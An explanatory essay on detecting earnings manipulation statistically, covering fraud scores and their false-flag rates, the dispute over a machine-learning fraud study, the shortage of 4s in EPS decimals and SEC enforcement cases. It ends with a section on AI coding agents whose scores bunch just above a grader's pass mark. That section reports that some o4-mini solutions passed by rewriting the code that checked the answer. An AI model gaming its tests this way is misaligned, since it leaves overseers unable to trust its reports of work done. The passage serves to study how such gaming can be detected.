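Enron's F-score of 2.76 is in the range that Dechow and colleagues call high risk, yet it corresponds to only about a 1% probability of a detected misstatement. The results for the whole sample are similar.

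| F-score above | Misstated firm-years flagged | Other firm-years flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 339 (68.6%) | 48,282 (36.3%) | 0.7% |
| 1.85 | about 161 (32.6%) | about 13,300 (10%) | 1.2% |
| 2.45 | 93 (18.8%) | 6,665 (5%) | 1.4% |

These figures may overstate the model's performance, because they come from the same firm-years that Dechow and colleagues used to fit it. Adding employee numbers, leases and share prices to the model hardly changed the detection rate.

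### Why most flags are wrong

The share of correct flags is low because misstatements that end in enforcement are rare. Suppose 0.5% of companies manipulate their accounts, and a test flags 70% of them and 15% of the rest. In a market with 20,000 companies, the test would correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag 2,985, so only about 2.3% of its flags would be correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
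|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Other companies | 2,985 | 16,915 | 19,900 |
| **Total** | **3,055** | **16,945** | **20,000** |

Only 70 of the 3,055 flagged companies, or 2.3%, are manipulators. A flagged company is still more than four times as likely to be a manipulator as a company picked at random. For at least half the flags to be right, the test would have to flag no more than 0.35% of honest companies.

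The answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of companies that manipulate. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) compares nine machine-learning models with logistic regression on 48,746 firm-years of Chinese listed companies, of which 6,790, or 13.9%, count as fraudulent. In that sample, the same hypothetical test would be right about 43% of the time. An analyst can't assume the same success rate in a market where known fraud is thirty times rarer.

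The base rate also depends on what the analyst is looking for. If the CFOs whom Dichev and colleagues surveyed were right about how common misrepresentation within GAAP is, many companies that a fraud score wrongly flags may be managing their earnings lawfully. But the 70% and 15% rates can't be assumed to hold for that broader group, because researchers measured scores like these on cases serious enough to attract the SEC's attention.

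### What a false flag costs

The tolerable number of false flags depends on who has to deal with them. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compared seven models by weighing the savings from the frauds they catch against the cost of flagging honest companies. Even the best models produced more than 100 false flags for every fraud.

Beneish's slides show the calculation for auditors. The data contain about 310 frauds and 136,000 honest observations. A typical newer model catches 70% of the frauds but also flags 40% of the honest observations.

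| | Number | Average value for the auditor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 217 | $156 million saved | $33.9 billion saved |
| Honest observations flagged | 54,400 | $1.2 million spent | $65.3 billion spent |

With these averages, an auditor breaks even at 130 false flags per fraud, and this model produces about 250. The median saving is $6.5 million and the median cost is $0.3 million, so most of the benefit comes from a few very large frauds. Catching one more fraud the size of WorldCom's could matter more than catching dozens of small ones, which a simple count of frauds caught doesn't reflect.

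Beneish and Vorst found all seven models too expensive for auditors, even among companies where misreporting was more likely. According to the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, auditors must investigate every company they flag, and their lawyers worry about being sued over false flags. Investors can avoid a flagged share, and the M-score produced a net benefit for them, as did the F-score with a high cutoff. The M-score is Beneish's own model, so an independent replication would be useful.

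Several models were worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations. Beneish and Vorst also estimated that a wrongly suspected company suffers little harm, based on how its share price reacts when the SEC refuses a freedom of information request about it. Such a refusal can hint at an investigation, but a public accusation would presumably do much more damage.

Dechow and colleagues offer a simpler way to choose a cutoff. If an investigation costs $1 and always finds any misstatement, investigating every firm-year with an F-score above 1 costs $48,621 and finds 339 misstatements, or $143 per misstatement. They conclude that an auditor should use this cutoff if missing a misstatement costs at least $143.

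A cutoff of 1 breaks even if each misstatement found is worth $143, but a higher cutoff may be more profitable. Investigating only scores above 2.45 costs $6,758 and finds 93 misstatements, which are worth $13,299 at $143 each, for a gain of $6,541. Lowering the cutoff from 2.45 to 1 adds 41,863 investigations and finds another 246 misstatements, but these cost $170 each to find, more than they are worth. The auditor should lower the cutoff only while the additional misstatements are worth more than they cost to find.

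### Machine learning and repeat offenders

A machine-learning model can find combinations of accounting figures that a researcher would not think to try. Bao, Ke and colleagues published a much-discussed example in 2020 and summarised it in *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). They studied US listed companies from 1991 to 2008 and, like Dechow and colleagues, took their fraud cases from SEC enforcement releases. Their method, RUSBoost, builds a long series of decision trees. For each tree, it randomly leaves out many non-fraud firm-years so that they don't heavily outnumber the few frauds, and it gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

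The dispute over their results concerns frauds that last for years. Suppose a company misstates its accounts from 2001 to 2005 and the SEC announces this in 2007. A researcher trains a model on accounts up to 2003 and tests it on those for 2005. If the training data label the company as a fraud, the model can learn to recognise this particular company in the test. The label also gives the model information that wasn't public until 2007.

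Bao and colleagues said they had dealt with this by relabelling such companies as honest in the training years. Walker, in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reran their code in 2021 and found that some fraudulent companies were still in both the training and test data. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, explains that when a company had missing data in the middle of a fraud, the dataset gave the earlier and later years separate identification numbers. The relabelling step then treated them as two frauds and left the earlier years labelled as fraudulent.

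Bao, Ke and colleagues defended their conclusions in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"*. In a 2022 erratum, quoted in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report* (2023), they admitted that about 10% of the frauds spanning both periods had kept their labels, and that this had improved the model's performance. Gow sets out the effect on the main results for 2003–2008.

| | As published | Corrected |
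|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model ranks a random fraud above a random honest firm-year | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| Quality of the ranking in the top 1%, compared with the model of Dechow and colleagues | 75% better | 13.2% worse |
| Frauds found in the top 1% by the machine-learning model | 16 | 10 |
| Frauds found in the top 1% by the model of Dechow and colleagues | 9 | 8 |

The first row barely changes because it measures the ranking of all companies, most of which rank too low for any investigator to reach. The top 1% matters more in practice, and the machine-learning model has lost most of its advantage there. Walker argues that the model's correct count is eight, not ten, which would make it a tie. Even a difference of ten to eight is too small to prove much.

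The erratum emphasizes the years 2003–2005, in which the machine-learning model still ranked best, but Gow objects that the original paper based its main results on 2003–2008. He recommends that the journal retract the paper and publish a corrected version. The erratum and the journal's report both use the term "coding error", which Gow and Walker dispute because the fault was in the data.

Newer studies report better results. Parker, Jiang and colleagues, in *Predicting Material Misstatements Using Machine Learning*, combine raw financial data with information about the audit and update their model as new data arrive. Their model predicted misstatements one and two years ahead better than existing models did. Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *Catch me if you can*, combine the F-score with a measure based on Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in many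 kinds of naturally occurring numbers. About 30% of such numbers should begin with a 1, and invented figures may not follow the pattern. The combined score was the most accurate in their tests. An auditor would still need to know how many honest companies each model flags for every fraud it finds.

Other researchers analyse the text of annual reports. Beneish puts the false positive rate of one such method, by Brown, Crowley and Elliott, at 49%. Large language models can process whole reports, but they make the problem of repeat offenders harder to avoid, because their training text may well include news stories about the frauds in the test. Removing the company's name may not help if the model can identify the company from its figures. A fair test needs frauds that were revealed after the model's training text ends, which leaves few cases.

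### Learning only from companies that were caught

All these models count a company as honest if nobody has caught it. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* estimates that about a third of frauds come to light. At that rate, the market of 20,000 companies would contain about 200 unknown manipulators in addition to the 100 known ones, and the table counts those 200 as honest.

If the test catches unknown manipulators as often as known ones, it flags 140 of them, and 6.9% of flags are correct instead of 2.3%. But the test may detect what gets companies caught rather than manipulation itself. If it flags unknown manipulators no more often than honest companies, it flags 30 of them, and 3.3% of flags are correct. Nobody can tell from the data which assumption is closer to the truth.

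With the other variables at their averages, a company that issues shares or debt has an F-score of 0.87, and one that doesn't has 0.31. Managers who need money have a reason to inflate earnings, but as Dechow and colleagues point out, the SEC is also more likely to review a company that is raising money. The coefficient on issuance could therefore partly reflect which companies the SEC reviews, and a regulator who relied on it would keep reviewing the same kinds of companies.

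The records are incomplete in other ways too. Gow found no enforcement release directed at Enron, perhaps because it went bankrupt so soon after the fraud came out. The only release connected with Enron in the data of Bao and colleagues concerns Citigroup, which helped arrange some of Enron's transactions. Bao and colleagues ended their sample in 2008 because the SEC pursued less accounting fraud from about 2009. A model trained on later years might therefore underestimate how common fraud was.

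Dechow and colleagues found that companies' F-scores averaged about 1.5 in the three years before the misstatement that the SEC identified, 1.9 during it and 1.0 afterwards. Some of the early flags counted as errors may therefore have reflected lawful earnings management, or misstatements that the SEC couldn't prove.

### When the cutoff becomes a target

Anyone can look up the M-score's coefficients, and the Kelley School offers an online calculator. The finance director of the invented company with a score of −1.65 could work out how to get below −1.78 before publishing the accounts. Selling $5 million of unpaid invoices to a bank for cash would be enough. The receivables index would fall from 1.5 to about 1.42 and accruals from 8% to 6.7% of assets, which would bring the score to −1.785. The sale could be lawful, and any false invoices among the remaining $85 million would stay in the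 accounts.

A machine-learning model is harder to work out by hand, but a company could game it without understanding it. Bao and colleagues put their code and data online, so an accountant could run draft accounts through their model and adjust the accounts until the score looked safe.

There is little reason to think this is common. Managers gain little by evading a score that auditors don't use, and Beneish says the M-score has continued to perform well since he published it. Managers would have more reason to evade it if a bank or regulator announced that it would investigate every company above −1.78. An analyst could then check whether M-scores bunch just below −1.78.

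## From a pattern to a case against one company

In the four-bin example, 340 companies reported a very small profit, and the excess mass was 73. If an auditor picks one of the 340 at random, the chance that its managers lifted its earnings over zero is 73 in 340, or about 21%. The 95% interval of 50 to 96 companies gives a range of 15% to 28%, provided the straight-line counterfactual is right.

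An investigator can add other evidence by multiplying odds. The starting odds that managers moved the company across the threshold are 73 to 267, or 0.27, which is a 22% chance. Evidence four times as common at companies that managers moved as at the rest raises the odds to 1.09 and the chance to 52%. To get from 22% to 90%, she needs evidence about 33 times as common. She can combine several weaker items to reach that, but only if they are independent. High accruals and a high fraud score aren't independent, because the score is partly based on accruals.

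Even 90% would only be the chance that managers did something to reach zero, whether or not it was allowed. The 73 would include the printing firm's owner, who broke no rules by postponing an overhaul, so the investigator also needs to know how many of the 73 did break them.

### What executives admit about their own companies

More than 99% of the CFOs whom Dichev and colleagues surveyed thought that at least some companies manage their earnings (Treasury & Risk, *Earnings Management Still Prevalent*, 2012), but they were describing companies in general. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations*, Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025) asked nearly a thousand executives about their own companies, all in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small US shares. The journal had agreed to publish the study if they followed their plan (Gies Business, 2025), so they had little reason to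 look for a striking result.

Of the executives who answered direct questions about 2018–2023, 26.8% disclosed at least one of five practices. *Gauging the True Rate of Corporate Earnings Manipulation* (Herbold, 2025) defines these practices.

| Practice at the executive's company | Admitted when asked directly | Estimate from the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing operations to meet a near-term target at the expense of long-term value | 18.0% | 29.9% |
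| Making bad news harder to find or understand | 8.8% | Not notably higher |
| Using choices that GAAP allows to misrepresent performance | 6.6% | Not notably higher |
| Deliberately withholding information that could put investors off | 3.9% | Not notably higher |
| Misstating the accounts with intent to mislead | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The list experiment gave other executives more privacy. Researchers show one group a list of harmless statements, such as "My commute to work is 45 minutes or longer". They show a second group the same list with a sensitive statement added, for instance that the company materially misrepresented its accounts to mislead. Each person reports only how many statements are true. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.12, about 12% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which people did.

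This privacy makes the estimates less precise. With 250 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the answers, the standard error would be about seven percentage points, so an estimate of 12% would have a 95% interval from below zero to 26%. Cade and colleagues describe their two higher results as "economically" higher, which refers to size, not statistical significance. The 12.4% also looks odd because it would make fraud nearly twice as common as misleading accounting within GAAP, which is an easier and safer way to raise profit. Part of the 12.4% may well be noise, though the true rate of fraud is surely not zero.

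The direct answers are better evidence, at least as a minimum. An executive has little reason to confess to something that didn't happen, and those with most to hide may have refused to take part. But the 27% that some people quote as the rate of earnings manipulation also includes obscure footnotes and withheld news, which don't change reported profit. Only the question about operations mentioned an earnings target. The figure also covers about five years, so a company that cut research spending once to reach a target counts in full, even if its accounts for the other years were blameless.

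The four-bin sample of 10,000 firm-years could consist of 2,000 companies followed for five years. At the survey's rates, 360 of them would have changed operations to meet a target at least once, and 132 would have used misleading accruals. The histogram at zero profit shows only 73 moves, which is compatible with the survey's rates because many managers were aiming at other thresholds or missed the one they aimed at.

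The survey also allows a rough estimate of how many of the 73 committed fraud, if we assume that managers reached zero by changing operations, by accruals within GAAP and by fraud in the same proportions as the survey's rates. The estimate is none using the direct answers and about 19 using the two higher figures from the list experiment. The chance that a given one of the 340 companies committed fraud would then be between zero and about 5%. This ignores companies that used more than one of these methods, but the histogram alone probably wouldn't justify an accusation under any version of the calculation.

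### The missing 4s

Investigators can learn more from a company's own history than from its place in a histogram. For example, they can check the first digit after the decimal point when its past EPS is calculated in cents. Jorgensen and colleagues found that at profitable companies this digit is 5 or more more often than chance would predict. AlixPartners' *Four Is the Loneliest Number* gives the example of 22.4 cents, which a company must report as 22, and 22.5 cents, which it may report as 23. A company with 100 million shares needs another $100,000 of net income to gain that tenth of a cent. Managers who want to report another cent should therefore be most tempted when the digit is 4.

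According to The Stanford Daily, Joseph Grundfest and Nadya Malenko looked for this in the reports of 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006. If nobody manipulated the figures, each digit should appear in the tenths-of-a-cent place about 10% of the time. Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street Loves to Round Up* quotes press coverage of their results: among nearly 489,000 quarterly figures, 4 appeared only 8.5% of the time. The digits 2 and 3 also appeared less often than expected, and every other digit appeared more often. One would expect this pattern if managers sometimes raised earnings per share by two or three tenths of a cent to round up, but more often by one tenth.

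A shortage of 1.5 percentage points, or about 7,300 missing 4s, can't be chance in so large a sample. But it gives almost no reason to suspect a company that reports a single 5, because even if every missing 4 had become a 5, only about 13% of the 5s would have started as 4s.

A long record is more useful. Over 40 quarters, a company that never manipulates its earnings has a 1.5% chance of reporting no 4s. Among 5,000 such companies, about 74 would have no 4s by chance. The number of real companies without 4s also depends on how many manipulate their earnings to round up.

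| How 4s fall to 8.5% of all results | Companies out of 5,000 with no 4 in 40 quarters |
|---|---|
| Every company avoids 15% of its 4s | 143 |
| 15% of companies avoid every 4, and the rest never interfere | 813 |

If a minority of companies did all the rounding, 750 of the 813 would be habitual rounders, so a missing 4 would be a very good clue. If every company did a little of it, the 143 would be no worse than the others. In *Quadrophobia*, Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2022) find that the habit persists, so the truth is probably nearer to the second row than an even spread would suggest. Their measure of aggressive reporting, based on each company's record, predicted later restatements, SEC enforcement actions and class actions. The shortage of 4s was larger where rounding up let the company meet the analysts' forecast, where executives' pay depended more on the share price, and where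 the company expected to breach its loan conditions.

These sensible motives make it unlikely that the 4s are missing by chance. But neither a missing 4 nor a small profit is illegal in itself. A company can legally add a tenth of a cent to its earnings per share by buying back some of its shares or by choosing the more favourable of two honest estimates. The link with enforcement actions may also partly reflect which companies the SEC chooses to review, as with the F-score. Restatements that companies make without prompting from the SEC would therefore be a fairer test.

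### From statistics to subpoenas

BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (June 2018) relayed a report that SEC enforcement officials had asked at least ten companies about accounting adjustments that could push up their EPS, and traced the inquiry to the research on missing 4s. The SEC (2020) later announced the first two cases from its EPS Initiative, which uses "risk-based data analytics" to look for accounting violations. The SEC did not name the statistics in the announcement or the two orders, so the link to the digit 4 is plausible but unconfirmed.

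Johnston, Fike and Mitsch, in *The SEC Closes the Cookie Jar*, count four cases up to April 2022.

| Company | Period | What the SEC found | Company's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (carpets) | April 2015 to mid-2016 | Costs of bonuses, stock grants and a consultant too low | $5 million |
| Fulton Financial (banking) | Late 2016 to mid-2017 | An allowance against an asset kept two quarters too long | $1.5 million |
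| Healthcare Services Group (cleaning and catering) | 2014 and 2015 | Lawsuit settlements booked late, and legal and audit costs cut | $6 million |
| Rollins (pest control) | Early 2016 and mid-2017 | Reserves cut by enough to round up EPS | $8 million |

Four cases are not many, and SEC Actions' *Earnings Management Keyed to A Poor Control Environment* (2022) notes that the SEC's efforts against earnings management have led to few cases. It adds that many of the SEC's accounting cases begin with a company restating its accounts. The four cases also don't give a success rate for the statistics, because that would require knowing how many companies had suspicious figures but ledgers that turned out to be in order, and the SEC has no reason to announce those.

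The orders do give the EPS a company should have reported, which outsiders rarely see. The SEC's findings allow a comparison with the reported EPS for five quarters in which a company exactly met the forecast.

| Company and quarter | Forecast and reported EPS | EPS with proper accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare Services Group, first quarter of 2014 | $0.21 | $0.20 |
| Healthcare Services Group, second quarter of 2015 | $0.23 | $0.17 |
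| Interface, third quarter of 2015 | $0.31 | $0.27 |
| Healthcare Services Group, third quarter of 2015 | $0.24 | $0.18 |
| Interface, first quarter of 2016 | $0.20 | $0.17 |

Only one of the five would have missed by a single cent. An analyst who assumes that companies at the forecast came from one cent below it would look for the missing companies in the wrong place. Some misstated quarters also fall short of the forecast, so they don't add to the bunching. Interface raised its EPS by two cents in the last quarter of 2015 and still fell a cent short. Healthcare Services Group missed by two cents in the second quarter of 2014, even after leaving out a settlement that would have made the miss larger. Both are examples of what Dechow and colleagues had suggested, that companies just below a threshold might have tried to reach it and failed.

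### Knowledge of the shortfall

Managers can adjust earnings to meet a forecast only if they know, before the books close, how far earnings are from it. Outsiders see only the final figure, but investigators can ask for the earlier drafts.

Interface's first draft of its results for the third quarter of 2015 showed EPS two cents below the forecast of $0.31. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Interface, Inc* (2020), the controller, Gregory Bauer, told his staff to book adjustments for "a pick up of about 740k". The same day, they cut the recorded cost of a stock grant by $628,000, but a new draft was still slightly short. Bauer and the CFO, Patrick Lynch, then had the staff cancel the entire $225,000 set aside for a consultant's bonus. This added $0.002 a share, just enough for EPS to round up to $0.31.

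There is similar evidence against the other companies. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Healthcare Services Group, Inc* (2021), the company's CFO told a colleague in June 2015 that reaching $0.23 was "going to be a stretch". On 4 July, the controller wrote to him that EPS was 21.50 cents and that she had reduced recorded legal costs by $200,000. Two days later the company took off another $400,000, and EPS became $0.23. At Rollins, the CFO had a spreadsheet that calculated how to move EPS by one cent by adjusting reserves, according to passages of the SEC's order reproduced on Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog.

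Every finance department compares its draft earnings per share (EPS) with the forecast, and an honest one will still correct mistakes afterward, so knowing the gap between the two isn't misconduct. Comparing draft and final EPS over many quarters would be more informative. If a company's drafts are scattered around the forecast while its final figures are usually just above it, the entries made in between produced the bunching. The draft is then the best available comparison for the reported figure, since the same company produced both within a few days.

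### Entries that nothing supported

Whether the extra profit was improper depends on the accounting entry that produced it. At Interface the judgement was unusually easy. A formula set the managers' bonuses, and its inputs came from the company's own forecasts, which Bauer and Lynch reviewed and the board received. In the second quarter of 2015, those forecasts implied the maximum bonus, 150% of the standard amount, while the accounts provided for well under 100%. The consultant's bonus was even easier to judge. He earned it evenly over the year, so the company owed him the money it had just removed from its costs.

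The settlement at Healthcare Services Group was closer to a real disagreement. In early 2014 the company had agreed to pay between $2.5 million and $3 million to employees who had sued over their wages. US rules require a company to book such a loss once it is probable and the amount can be estimated. The CFO, John Shea, took the view that the loss was neither probable nor possible to estimate, because the court had yet to give final approval and employees could still submit claims. The SEC answered that he knew the company meant to settle and roughly what it would cost. He had also kept no record of any analysis, so it was hard to show that he had reached his view honestly at the time.

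Fulton used an independent expert to value the asset, its rights to collect payments on mortgages it had sold. In January 2017 the expert's valuation was high enough to require Fulton to cancel the whole allowance and book more profit. A manager asked whether there was any opportunity to change the assumptions "to lower the value", and the expert supplied a lower figure a couple of hours later, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Fulton Financial Corporation* (2020). Nobody told the audit committee or the external auditor about the earlier version. On paper, the entry had better support than anything at Interface, and only the messages behind the report showed how Fulton had obtained that support.

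Investigators also have to check when the supporting documents were created. Interface gave the SEC documents that seemed to justify the entries but did not exist when the staff made those entries, and an employee certified some altered documents as original records.

### Reasons that change from quarter to quarter

Late entries are common in honest accounts. Fulton planned to close its books in two days, but it had twice increased the same allowance on the third day, lowering its profit both times. Lateness became suspicious when Fulton used it selectively. In the first quarter of 2017, the expert's report again called for cancelling the remaining $1.3 million of the allowance. Fulton was on course to beat the forecast by three cents and left the allowance in place. It told its audit committee that the report had arrived too late, although the report had arrived on the second day. In the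 next quarter, managers wanted to delay the decision until late in the close, when they would have a clearer idea of EPS. They then cancelled the allowance. Without the cancellation, Fulton would have missed the forecast by a cent.

The entry that let Fulton meet the forecast followed its accounting policy and agreed with the expert's valuation. An auditor who examined only that quarter would have found nothing wrong with the entry, because the fault lay in the two previous quarters, when Fulton reported too little profit. Yim's model includes this kind of saving for bad times, and a search limited to companies that just met the forecast would miss the under-reporting.

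Shea's reasons changed too. He had said the settlement should wait for the court's final approval, which he expected in the fourth quarter of 2014. But he booked it in the third quarter, still without approval, explaining that the deadline for claims had passed. The company was already reporting a loss of $22.2 million that quarter, so another $2.5 million made little difference. If he had waited for the approval, the company would probably have missed the fourth-quarter forecast by a cent.

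Interface's treatment of one asset is harder to explain innocently. It had paid for a consultant's life insurance and overstated its claim on the policy by $871,140. Bauer should have written off the excess at once, but he spread it over ten months. At the end of 2015 he reversed half of what he had written off, and in early 2016, when sales were weak, he reversed the rest. A few days later he raised the asset's value by another $210,000 and remarked, "Think we are gonna need that cash surrender value". The day after Interface announced it had met the forecast, he started writing the asset down again. The company's need for profit explains this sequence, which no change in the insurance policy would.

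### What the SEC charged

Despite these messages, the SEC charged Interface and Bauer under two antifraud provisions that require it to show only negligence, Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act. These prohibit obtaining money through misleading statements and engaging in practices that would deceive a buyer. The SEC did not use Section 17(a)(1), which requires intent. It did find that Bauer and Lynch acted "willfully", but in securities law that means only that a person knew what he was doing, whether or not he knew that it broke a rule.

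NYU's database of enforcement actions lists the same two clauses for Shea at Healthcare Services Group and for Paul Northen, the CFO of Rollins. For the Rollins case, Johnston and colleagues also list Section 13(b)(5) of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers people who knowingly falsify records or get round a company's controls. That charge does require knowledge, but knowingly falsifying a record is not the same as intending to deceive investors. Fulton faced no antifraud charge. Its expert had said that the lower value was within the acceptable range, and the SEC faulted Fulton for describing its valuation process inaccurately, keeping inaccurate books and lacking proper controls.

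All four cases ended in settlements, which leave open whether anyone meant to mislead. A settlement lets the SEC avoid proving intent and lets executives avoid the most serious accusation. Interface, Fulton and Healthcare Services Group neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court has tested the SEC's account of the messages.

To prove fraud, the SEC would have had to show more than a wish to reach the forecast. Bauer's request for $740,000 shows that he wanted more profit, but not that he believed the original expense for the stock grant was correct when he cut it. The bonus accrual is better evidence, because he understood the bonus formula and had the forecasts in front of him, so he could see that the accrual was too low. People's conduct after the investigation began may be better evidence still. According to Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors, Interface suspended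 Bauer after it learned that he had added notes to documents for the SEC. Someone who adds a justification years later probably suspects that the original entry lacked one, although a frightened accountant might do the same for an entry he had thought was right. Hagens Berman called Interface "Guilty of Securities Fraud" in its headline, which went further than the SEC's findings.

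## What can make AI outputs collect just past a grader's pass mark

Suppose a company gives 1,000 tasks to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs. A grader runs tests on each finished program and scores it from 0 to 1. A program passes if it scores at least 0.80. An analyst can count the scores just below and just above 0.80 and test for a jump, as she would with earnings around zero.

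She needs the scores themselves, because a list of passes and failures doesn't show how the scores are distributed around the pass mark. Her bins also have to fit the steps between possible scores. With 20 tests per task, every score is a multiple of 0.05, which creates the same problem as earnings in whole cents. If only a perfect score passes, no score can be above the mark, and a cluster at the mark may only mean that the tasks were easy.

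She can run the agent again on the same tasks with a different pass mark, which is a big advantage over an accounting researcher, who can't make a company repeat a year with a different analysts' forecast. She will probably need to do this, because several different processes can produce a pile-up just past 0.80, and some of them involve no cheating.

### Agents that stop as soon as they pass

Many agents revise their output in a loop until a grader accepts it. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* suggests giving its Claude models goals such as "get the homepage Lighthouse score to 90 or above, stop after 5 tries". Lighthouse is a Google tool that rates web pages out of 100. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a similar loop, in which the session goes idle once the grader returns "satisfied". The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for settling on an option that is good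 enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding an acceptable one.

Suppose an agent's first program scores 0.50. Each honest revision adds between 0 and 0.05, with every amount equally likely, and the agent stops when its score reaches 0.80. The last revision starts from below 0.80 and adds at most 0.05, so every final score lies between 0.80 and 0.85.

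| Final score | 0.80–0.81 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.84–0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents out of 1,000 | 360 | 280 | 200 | 120 | 40 |

About three quarters of the agents finish below 0.825. Lower final scores are more common because almost any revision can raise a score from just below the mark to 0.805, but reaching 0.845 takes a revision that adds more than 0.045. The agents make about 13 revisions on average, every revision improves the program, and no agent deceives anyone.

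Limiting the number of tries changes the shape of the score distribution. Suppose first-attempt scores are spread evenly, with 100 agents in each 0.05-wide bin, and agents that haven't passed can revise up to five times.

| Score | 0.70–0.75 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.85–0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Final scores | 100 | 100 | 350 | 100 |

Five revisions add 0.125 to a score on average, or two and a half bins, so 250 agents cross the pass mark of 0.80. Agents from lower bins replace those that leave the bins just below the mark, so there is a surplus above it but no shortage below. In earnings data, managers who can make up only small shortfalls leave a gap just below zero. A similar gap just below 0.80 would need an explanation other than these revisions, such as a user allowing extra tries to agents that have nearly passed.

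### Training that rewards only passing

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded attempts at a task more likely. The reward is often all or nothing. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 if a test program reported success and 0 if it didn't, plus a basic reward for formatting.

With a pass mark of 0.80, an all-or-nothing reward is the same for a score of 0.81 as for 0.99. Training can still push the average score well past the mark, because a model's scores vary between attempts and an average of exactly 0.80 would mean failing half the time. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, raising the average to 0.85 cuts the failure rate to about 16%, and raising it to 0.90 cuts the rate to about 2%.

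| Average score | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass | 50% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |

Training can still gain a lot when the average score is 0.85 but very little beyond 0.90, so it should produce a broad hump of scores some way above the pass mark, with no jump at the mark itself. A penalty for long answers would pull the hump closer to the mark. Lowering the mark to 0.70 after training should not move the hump, unless the model learned in training to adjust to the mark given in its instructions.

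### Keeping only the attempts that pass

A developer might run an agent many times on a task and publish only an attempt that passed. This removes all scores below the pass mark of 0.80, and the remaining scores can lie surprisingly close to it. Honest passes cluster more tightly near the mark when the task is harder to pass. If scores are normally distributed with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, only 2.3% of attempts pass, and 73% of those score below 0.85. If the average is 0.80 instead, half of the attempts pass, and 38% of those score below 0.85.

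Keeping only the outputs that pass can also raise the share produced by cheating. To build a training set, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles from an OpenAI model, o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating, for instance by rewriting the code that checked the answer. Because nearly every attempt passed, the selection hardly changed the share of cheats. It could raise that share much more on harder tasks. If 20 of 1,000 attempts pass honestly and another ten pass by cheating, cheats make up only 1% of all attempts but a third of those kept.

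As with companies missing from a database, the analyst can correct the problem by putting the discarded attempts back, or by plotting only the first attempt at each task.

### Graders who round up

The grader can also create a pile-up. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) found that the marks language models gave were mostly close to zero or full marks, with a small peak at 50%. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), two DeepSeek models gave 0.5 especially often. If the pass mark were 0.5, this tendency would produce a jump there, and the jump would stay at 0.5 if the pass mark changed. A jump caused by a grader who wants the work to pass would move with the pass mark.

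The clearest evidence of such graders comes from the Regents exams, which New York's high school students take in five core subjects. Scores run from 0 to 100. Students need 65 in each subject for a standard diploma, though some older students could get a lesser one with 55. Until 2012, teachers at each student's own school marked the exams.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.6 million core exams taken in New York City from 2004 to 2010. There were too few scores just below the cutoffs of 55 and 65, and too many at or just above them. Students could hardly have arranged this, because only the graders had the charts that convert points into a final score. Retakes can also produce bunching, so the researchers used only each student's first attempt at an exam. They estimated, using a polynomial counterfactual like the one tax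 economists use, that teachers had inflated about 6% of all core exams and 44% of those near a cutoff.

After newspapers reported the pattern in early 2011, the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers that had just failed. The city then moved marking to central sites staffed by teachers from other schools, starting with a pilot at some schools in 2012. The table gives the share of exams near the cutoff of 65 whose scores teachers inflated.

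| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% (not significant) | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The pilot is the most convincing part because inflation persisted at the other schools in 2012, so a general change in students or exams can't explain why it vanished where outsiders marked the papers. Dee and colleagues add that no school tried central marking without the ban on re-scoring, so central marking alone might not have been enough.

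The teachers who inflated scores had no obvious selfish motive. In an experiment that offered staff at some schools bonuses based partly on exam results, those schools inflated 41.3% of the scores near a cutoff, compared with 44.2% at schools without the bonuses. Dee and colleagues think teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. A grader that gains nothing from passing an AI's output may cause bunching just above the pass mark too.

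Dee and colleagues argue that even if the teachers were correcting marking errors, they corrected only those that hurt the student, and only as far as the cutoff. Software can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the pass mark is 0.80, a program deserves 0.78, and a model grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.03. The program has a 25% chance of passing if the grader scores it once. If the software has each failure rescored, up to three scores in all, the chance rises to 58%.

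### Outputs altered to reach the mark

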